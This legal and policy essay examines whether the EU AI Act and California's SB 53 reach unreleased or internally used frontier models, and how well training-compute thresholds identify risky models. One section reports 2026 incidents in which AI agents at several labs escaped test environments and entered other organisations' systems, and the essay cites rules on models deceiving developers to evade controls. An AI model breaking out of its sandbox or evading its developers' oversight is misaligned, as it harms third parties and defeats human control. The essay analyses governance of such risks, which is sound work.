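The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before that point. Placing a model on the market means first making it available on the Union market, which under Article 3(10) requires supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company is a model's provider only if it places the model on the market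 under its own name.

Together, these provisions suggest that a company that does not supply its model to anyone is not a provider and has no duties for it. Zhang Ying reads the Act this way in a Chinese legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), and regards the result as a loophole. Zhang expects lawmakers to eventually create a "quasi-provider" category for companies whose models are still in training or testing.

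The Act's rules for AI systems, the products that developers build around models, support the same reading. A system comes within the Act when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union". The Act has no such alternative for models, so the legislators apparently chose not to cover a company's own use of them.

Some of the Act's remedies also depend on a model having been released. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, but these measures would achieve nothing if the model had never left the company. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as "product legislation" and thinks lawyers have not agreed whether the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its developer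 has finished testing it. However, the Office can also require a provider to reduce risks, which would make sense before release.

### The case for including them

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the compute threshold, which may be before training starts. This suggests that the Act already governs the model at that point, but it does not prove that the provider's other duties have begun.

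The recitals on systemic risk provide better support for covering unreleased models. They call for providers to assess and reduce risks along a model's "entire" lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to begin with the large pre-training run. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to work on risk continuously from then on, and to assess it more thoroughly before key decisions. The code of practice expressly includes development before a model is placed on the market. The Commission told Soares that the duties last until the model is retired. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

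The purpose of these duties supports the same conclusion. A developer that first assesses at release whether its model might escape human control does so too late, because the model may already have had access to the company's computers for months.

One way to reconcile the lifecycle duties with the exclusion for research is to say that release makes the developer a provider, which must then answer for how it managed risks from the start of training. A developer that plans a release would have to act as if the duties already applied, because the Commission could later examine what it had done. This reading fits the words of Article 3(63) fairly well, but it does not cover a model that the developer never releases.

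It also gives companies a bad incentive to keep a model internal after an incident. Suppose a partly trained model breaks into a hospital's network three months before its planned release. If the company cancels the release and keeps the model for its own staff, it never becomes the model's provider and isn't liable for anything under the Act. The Commission's broader reading avoids this result by applying the duties from the start of training, but it is harder to reconcile with the definitions.

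Pistillo warns against confusing two questions: what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model that its developer only ever uses internally.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

The European Commission's guidelines list examples of placing a model on the market. Most involve giving outsiders access, for instance through a download or an app, but the last covers a company's internal use of a model, if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

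This example comes from recital 97, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that do neither of these things. The Commission infers that internal use that does either one counts as placing the model on the market. A lawyer could object that exempting some internal uses does not make all the others a supply on the market. The guidelines also refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product that a firm makes for its own use is not normally considered placed on the market. Still, the exemption would have no purpose if internal use never counted as placing a model on the market.

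Suppose a company, Cedar, sells a chatbot in the EU and keeps a stronger model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for itself. If the stronger model checks every customer's request for misuse, it is arguably essential to the chatbot service, so Cedar has placed it on the market. The same is true if Cedar uses the model to sort job applications from people in France, because this affects their rights. If the model only writes minutes of staff meetings, the exemption seems to apply.

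Even that exemption may not apply to a model this large. Recital 97 goes on to say that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that such models can never use the exemption, or only that they must meet whatever duties otherwise apply, which would add little. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override an article, so the sentence is unlikely to decide the matter by itself.

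Cedar might also use its model to design and train a successor, which is one of the internal uses that worry safety researchers most. Pistillo notes that the code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Yet Article 3(63), read literally, excludes a model "used for research", whether the model is doing the research or being studied.

Article 2(8) is narrower, because it exempts research activity *regarding* a model. Cedar's staff do research regarding the model when they test it, but when they use it to work on its successor, the research concerns the successor and the existing model is a tool. Recital 97 similarly limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The narrower reading seems better, because a company could otherwise run a model at any scale and for any length of time if the work was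 research.

Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Cedar could not use this exemption for a model that also checked customers' requests. It would have a better argument if the model did only research. But recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and work on the next commercial chatbot looks more like the second.

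Pistillo proposes reconciling these provisions by treating research and testing before internal deployment as outside the Act, and models or systems as covered once they are deployed internally. The exemption for purely scientific work would remain. Coverage would begin when staff moved from testing a model to relying on it for their work. A company could usually identify when this happened, though perhaps not the exact day.

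The proposal is easier to defend for systems than for models, since only systems have a rule about own use. Recital 97 could extend the argument to models, because it treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal coding assistant could be such a system. But the recital's next sentence contains the exemption for purely internal processes, so a company could agree that its assistant is such a system and still deny having any duties for the model.

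### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's reached three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the Commission's inquiries as cases that could decide whether the AI Act applies to models before their release.

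*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission asked leading providers about security, including whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

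On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research.

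The lawyers' argument depends on which model was being tested, because Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model reaches the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not use the exemption for Sol's part in the incident.

OpenAI has a stronger case that the internal-only research model is not covered. The Commission regards a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, so it could reply that a research version of a model already on sale shares that model's status. If OpenAI had trained the research model from scratch, the Commission would have to rely on the arguments about internal use or on its view that duties begin with pre-training.

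The Commission might also argue that because the agents reached real systems, this was testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. This argument is weaker because the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep their agents inside test environments.

Incident reports also do not settle whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the Act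 is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A company might therefore report an incident out of caution, or not report it because the harm was minor, without taking any position on whether the Act covers the model.

The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the Commission fined either company, the EU courts could decide the issue on appeal.

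### What reaches internal use in California

California's SB 53 avoids most of this argument because it makes a company a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and it has no general exemption for research. A large frontier developer must cover risks from internal use in its safety framework and its regular reports to the state, and must review its safeguards before deciding to use a frontier model extensively inside the company.

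A developer does not have to publish its report on a new frontier model until it deploys the model. The definitions in Counsel Stack limit deployment to making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access does not count if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving the model to outside safety testers is therefore not deployment, but giving it to fifty banks to help them find weaknesses in their own software is, even though the public cannot use it.

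Cedar has arguably placed its stronger model on the EU market by using it to check customers' requests there, but it has probably not deployed the model under California's law, because the customers use only the chatbot. Cedar would not have to tell the public in California that the model existed, though it would have to give the state its assessments of internal use if it had enough revenue to be a large frontier developer.

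California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrower than its definition of a frontier developer. A critical safety incident generally requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test may not meet this definition. So even if the models in the 2026 incidents had exceeded 10^26 operations, which is not publicly established, California might not have required a report. The EU's reporting duty could be broad enough to cover such incidents, but whether it applies to an unreleased model remains in dispute.

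### Models trained abroad

The AI Act applies to providers that offer models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. If an American company trains a model in Texas and offers it to nobody in the EU, the model is normally outside the Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper for scientists, compares the Act's reach with that of the EU's data protection law and warns that researchers in the United States may have to comply if no research exception applies to them.

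A model can also reach the EU through another company. Suppose Cedar licenses its model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The European Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market and Cedar as its provider, unless Cedar had clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. A licence that didn't mention Europe would not meet that condition. If Cedar had met it, the Canadian firm would be the provider.

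The rule on own use applies only to use "in the Union", so the location of internal use matters. Researchers in Dublin who work with an American model might bring a system within the Act, while their colleagues in San Francisco would not. The Act also applies to foreign companies if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. This probably does not include an agent's break-in at a European company, since nobody there chose to use the agent's output. The location of the victims still matters, because the definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market.

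SB 53's definitions contain no territorial limit, so on their face they cover a person who trains a frontier model anywhere. But California's Supreme Court explained in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) that courts presume a statute does not govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A laboratory that trains a model in Shanghai and has no offices, staff or users in California is therefore probably outside the act. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so the act would still cover them if they rented a data centre in another state or did not release a model.

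## Does training compute identify the frontier?

The EU and California can identify the right models with a compute threshold only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Two papers contain most of the arguments about whether it is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

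### The argument for compute

The argument is that training a model with more compute lowers its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and that a model with lower loss is more capable and therefore more dangerous.

The link between compute and loss is the firmest. Kaplan and colleagues, among others, found that loss falls predictably as compute grows. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a model trained with ten times as much compute has

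10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.71

times the prediction error, a reduction of 29%.

The link between loss and ability is looser. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that abilities can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually. Scoring explains part of this apparent suddenness. A model gets no credit for a nearly correct answer to a mathematics problem, so its score can stay at zero while it improves.

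A more capable model is more dangerous because someone who can use it to write better software can usually use it to write better attacks too. People also rely more on a capable model, so its failures matter more. But the danger also depends on other things, such as how many people want to misuse AI and how well society copes with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

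Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly for practical reasons. A large training run can need tens of thousands of chips, so developers work out its compute in advance, before there is a model to test. Compute is also hard to disguise. A developer can often lower its model's benchmark score without making the model much less useful, but cutting the training compute produces a weaker model. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. No cloud company can do this for a developer that uses its own data centres, and Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may have to monitor a developer's computing resources to verify its total.

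Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and 10^25 about $7 million, assuming a rather optimistic price for renting chips. This protection weakens over time, because the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $31 million by the end of 2026.

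### Hooker's objections

Hooker points out that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. No deployed model had passed 10^26 at the time, so the American threshold rested on a forecast that future models would bring new dangers. Hooker thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If so, a legislature could have a reliable forecast of a model's loss and still not know where to set the threshold.

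Hooker also argues that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon 180B, for example, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters.

These comparisons concern parameters, but compute also depends on the amount of training data. BLOOM's developers used about 366 billion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much. A small model can therefore outperform a large one simply because it had more training.

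The Falcon example is better evidence for Hooker. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the small Llama 3 beat it with less than a fifth of the compute. The two models were released less than a year apart. Hooker attributes gains like this to better data and training methods, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what a compute threshold is for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that more efficient training weakens the link between them, but they expected it to weaken gradually.

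### Testing the proxy on eight models

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Bommasani and colleagues named eight frontier models in March 2025 and chose them for capability, so their list can be used to check this claim. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind published models, has estimated the training compute of two of them and thinks two more exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The other figures below apply the 6ND formula to the developers' published numbers of active parameters and tokens, so they leave out training after the main run.

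| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| o3 (OpenAI) | No figure | Probably | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | No figure | Probably | Unknown |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Hunyuan-Turbo S (Tencent) | 5.4 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |
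| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 3.5 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |

Half the models on the list exceed the EU's training compute threshold, and only one clearly exceeds California's. Grok-3 took about 13 times as much compute to train as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 140 times as much as R1, yet all three were on the list. Companies at the frontier in 2025 had used a lot of compute by the standards of a few years earlier, but the amount was a poor guide to which models were best.

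Epoch AI's data cannot show how closely compute tracks ability. When companies don't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, so any correlation between those scores and estimates is partly a result of the method. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

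Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that using training compute to identify the frontier might be failing because companies were running short of good text, gaining less from larger pre-training runs, and turning to models that reason at length before answering. Caputo thought the EU's wording about "cumulative" compute would have to be read very broadly to cover this shift. The Commission has since clarified in its guidelines that compute used for reinforcement learning counts, which answers part of the objection.

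Reinforcement learning also undermines a recommendation by Heim and Koessler. They wanted regulators to measure only pre-training compute, since later training usually added about 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were citing pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that had failed, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model had both become more important. Counting all training compute would include reinforcement learning but still leave out the compute used to run a model.

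### How many models are above each threshold?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, the latest from mid-2025, that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. It looked at releases from companies with enough chips, the top models on several benchmark leaderboards and the most popular large models on Hugging Face. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative, and the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

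Some of these models are odd candidates for a law on systemic risk. One belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, and three are video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. The video generators meet the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models because they turn text into video. If the compute estimates are right, the compute presumption also puts them in the systemic-risk class. A video generator could help manipulate people on a large scale, but it is unlikely to help anyone make a nerve agent.

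Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects growth in the number of models above such thresholds. It first forecasts the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumes that the training compute of other notable models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was in the past, with an adjustment for how many models cluster near the top. It draws each year's models at random from that distribution and counts those above a given threshold. The low figures come from scenarios in which investment stalls and fewer companies keep up with the leader, and the high figures from scenarios in which investment booms and more companies keep up.

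A separate forecast from 2025 also extrapolated from existing trends, but gave a 90% confidence interval in place of scenarios.

| Forecast | Date | Threshold | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | 10^26 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | 10^26 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Separate forecast | End of 2028 | 10^25 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Separate forecast | End of 2028 | 10^26 | 45 | 81 | 148 |

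The two forecasts are compatible. If Epoch AI's median grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would reach about 118 at the end of 2028, which is higher than the other forecast's median of 81 but within that forecast's range.

A regulator could face more models than this, because Epoch AI counts only notable ones. It knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 were notable. It also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But the totals include models that their developers have withdrawn.

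Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, so it is hard to say how accurate the forecasts have been so far. Crowell & Moring's count for 2026, only a handful above 10^26, is closer to Epoch AI's low scenario than to its median.

A large count matters because somebody has to supervise the models. When the EU's enforcement powers began, the unit responsible for evaluating them had 36 staff, according to Stan. That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's list, but with 165 models, each person would have four or five. The work may not grow quite that fast, since one provider's models can share much of their documentation. Still, supervising an oil company's mediocre model would leave staff less time for better ones.

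### A fixed threshold drifts in two directions

Suppose the largest training run grows by a factor of g every year. A threshold level with the largest run today will be a tenth of it after

t = ln 10 / ln g years

The training compute of the largest models grows tenfold in 1.7 years if it quadruples each year, the rate that Heim and Koessler report, and in 1.4 years if it grows fivefold each year. Epoch AI's rate of 4.6 times a year gives 1.5 years. A legislature could therefore set its threshold at the compute of the largest existing model, and less than two years after the law took effect it would cover models trained with a tenth of the compute of the new largest model.

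Growth in training compute may have slowed. If compute had kept growing 4.6 times a year, the largest run would have gone from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to about 6.6 × 10^27 in November 2026. Reports from that time put the leading models at roughly 10^27, only about twice Grok-3's figure. Both figures are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the largest runs have been outgrowing the American threshold more slowly than forecasters expected.

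In October 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written and that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes) reports Sacks's response that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which would put those models at about 10^27 FLOP, and that it would impose costs that big laboratories could absorb more easily than small ones.

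This objection depends on what else is in the bill. According to BestHub, Amodei had earlier proposed mandatory testing for models above 10^25 FLOP only if the company also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. If the draft has a similar condition, it would not cover most start-ups.

Sacks's comparison also measures distance from the leader rather than danger. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer using the same amount of compute in 2026 can build a much better model because data and methods have improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned more generally that progress in hardware and software would make any given level of ability cheaper to reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing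 AI through compute.

Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses more dangerous models and also covers more models that are far from the best. Suppose that helping an amateur make a biological weapon takes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today, and that the compute needed for any given ability halves every year. After two years, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP can do the same, and a threshold of 10^26 misses it. Of the covered models that are far from the best, some will be dangerous and some will not, and their distance from the leader does not help to tell them apart.

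### Distilled models

Distillation weakens the link between a model's ability and its training compute more directly than general progress does. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no distillation, that model solved only 47%.

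The fine-tuning was cheap. If each example was 10,000 tokens long and the model went through them all twice, it took

6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of what the original Qwen model had taken. Even with the compute that R1 used to write the examples, the total is far below both thresholds. One mathematics competition does not prove that the student was as good as R1 at everything, and a distilled model may well be weaker on tasks that its examples did not cover.

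SB 53 and the EU's compute presumption do not cover a distilled model whose training compute falls below their thresholds. The EU's capability test could still cover it, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, but only if the model matched the most advanced ones, and few distilled models do. The distillation clause that New York dropped did not depend on how a model's capabilities compared with those of other models.

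### Compute at the time of use

A model below a training compute threshold can also match models above it by using more compute per answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites results from the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, although o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

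The extra cost need not deter a determined user. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, or 7.4 × 10^13 for a 1,000-token answer. Ten thousand times as much computation would cost about 74 cents at one dollar per 10^18 operations. Companies run chips less efficiently when answering users than when training, but even at ten times that price the answer would cost about $7.

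Skill, as well as money, limits what someone can gain from extra compute. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it well, because gains level off until researchers find a way past each plateau. An ordinary criminal with an old model would therefore gain less than the increase in compute implies, while a skilled laboratory might gain a great deal.

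Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. The EU could still cover such a model through its capability test if the Commission judged it by what it can do with plenty of compute. The Bletchley and Seoul definitions compare a model with the most advanced ones, but neither specifies how much compute the model may use in that comparison.

### Specialised biology models

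Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. One of the largest public examples is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This training compute is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a fortieth of California's. The model's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution against misuse. A developer that did not take this precaution would have no additional duties under either law's rules for frontier models.

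A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because Evo 2 is too specialised to meet either law's test of generality. Its training compute was, however, about twenty times the separate biological threshold in Executive Order 14110. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute may be very risky, and they expect other regulation to address part of this risk. Whether it does depends on laws about pathogens and laboratories, which were mostly written for physical materials.

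### Systems of models and tools

The software around a model can change what the model can do without changing its training compute. In 2024 researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bug reports from software projects. When they gave it relevant files and asked for a fix, it solved 1.3% of the problems. When they let it search, edit and run the code through an interface designed for the purpose, it solved 12.5%. Both tests used the same model, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

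A system can also divide its work among several models. If a company combines three models that each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total is 2.7 × 10^25, but no single model passes the EU threshold. The combined system is not equivalent to one model trained with the total compute, since three mediocre models do not necessarily make a good one. But it may do things that none of the models can do alone.

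Caputo sees the AI Act's focus on models as a growing weakness, because systems and agents may replace models as important sources of risk. Even if the Commission took a model's tools into account, it would designate only the model, not the model and tools together. SB 53 does not cover a system either, unless the system contains a frontier model.

The table shows how the main definitions apply to each case, assuming that every model is below both compute thresholds and that the distilled model matches the best.

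| Case | Bletchley and Seoul | EU compute presumption | EU capability test or designation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Model using far more compute per answer | Unclear | Missed | Possibly covered | Missed |
| Dangerous biology model | Covered by Bletchley only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Several models with tools | Clearly covered by Seoul only | Missed | Possibly, through one of the models | Missed |

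### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers have released some of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models are a hard test for compute thresholds because many of their developers have limited access to advanced chips. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that American export controls already push Chinese companies to use compute efficiently, and that thresholds give everyone another reason to do so.

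Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes four Chinese models: ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25, Zhipu's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25 and GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25. None is close to 10^26. The best-known open-weight models of 2025 are below both thresholds if only pre-training counts. Their developers' published figures give about 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's V3, 3.0 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 4.8 × 10^24 for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

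These estimates place the models below California's threshold of 10^26 much more reliably than below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K2 would need 33 times its pre-training compute to reach California's threshold, and nothing suggests that Moonshot used anything like that much on later training. It would need only a little over three times its pre-training compute to reach the EU's. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, which both count under EU rules, could conceivably make up the difference. Qwen3 is only about a factor of two below the EU threshold.

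Reliable public estimates of training compute do not seem to exist for the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026, but the 6ND formula gives a rough idea of what reaching 10^26 FLOP would require. A model with 50 billion active parameters would have to train on about 333 trillion tokens. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's entire stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens. A developer could still reach the threshold by repeating data, generating more or doing a great deal of reinforcement learning. But a mixture-of-experts model of that size could be very capable and still fall well short of it.

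If a model trained below the legal compute thresholds is less than a year behind the state of the art, Brundage and colleagues would call it frontier AI. California's definition would exclude it, even if its developer had offices in San Francisco and billions in revenue. In the EU, its status would depend on the capability test or a designation. Excluding such a model is more serious if its weights are openly available, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

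### Can a later test correct the filter?

Heim and Koessler can accept most of this evidence because they propose compute only as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, then use slower, more accurate tests, such as evaluations of dangerous capabilities, to decide what the developer has to do. Some precautions could apply from the start, but regulators should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

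Other laws also use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. American environmental regulators check whether contaminants exceed certain concentrations before they carry out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that number.

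A second test can correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. Suppose ten of 200 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 40 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. A perfect second test would clear the 32 harmless models, but nobody would examine the two dangerous models that the threshold missed. A compute threshold can therefore serve as an inexact first filter only if it is set low enough to miss very few dangerous models, or if the law has another way to bring in the ones it misses.

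In principle, the EU can correct both errors. The presumption can be rebutted for a model above the threshold, and a model below it can still be covered through the capability test or designation. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only part of the test with a definite cut-off and the AI Office has limited staff. That seems right so far, since no designation or successful rebuttal is publicly known.

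The definitions in California, New York and Illinois include neither correction. These states do require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk, which is a kind of second test. The assessment can affect how a developer handles a model, so a harmless model should need little more than paperwork, but it does not change which models the law covers. Executive Order 14110 was closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind, because it used compute mainly to require reports and test results.

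Courts might also give compute more weight than defenders of compute thresholds intend. The Institute for Law and AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how judges and regulators could use training compute as a proxy for risk under existing law, even where no statute sets a threshold. A developer sued over a small model might then cite its low compute as evidence that the model was safe, but distilled models make that inference unreliable.

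Heim and Koessler also suggest that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold, because mistakes are more serious when the duties are heavy. The EU and California do the opposite. The EU imposes heavier duties at a lower threshold, while California mostly requires reports and frameworks but sets its threshold ten times higher. The EU can defend its choice by citing the right of rebuttal. California's choice is harder to defend, because publishing a basic report is a small burden, and a lower threshold for that duty alone would cover more of the models that the 10^26 threshold misses.

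## Who may change the definition, and by what standard

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops matching the models its drafters meant to cover, so its usefulness after a few years depends on who can revise it and what standard they must follow. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, while California, New York and Illinois need new legislation to change theirs. A US federal agency could revise a threshold if Congress gave it the power, but courts have recently narrowed what agencies may do with vaguely worded powers.

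### The Commission's two tools

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. It can raise or lower the thresholds, and it has also mentioned introducing additional ones. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under a power the legislators gave it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period to six months, and an objection from either stops the act.

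The Commission probably could not use this power to replace the capability test with a revenue test, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Its duty to act applies only "when necessary", and the Commission judges when that is, so it would be hard for anyone to force an update.

The Commission can also rewrite its guidelines without consent from Parliament or the Council. The guidelines contain the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models and the one-third rule for modified ones. The working paper the Commission published for consultation in 2025 set the first threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick notes, and the final version raised it tenfold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they are the basis for its enforcement. A company near either threshold therefore has to watch for new guidelines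 almost as closely as for new laws. Until the guidelines change, it has some protection, because the Court of Justice held in a 2005 cartel case that the Commission needs good reasons to depart from its own published guidelines.

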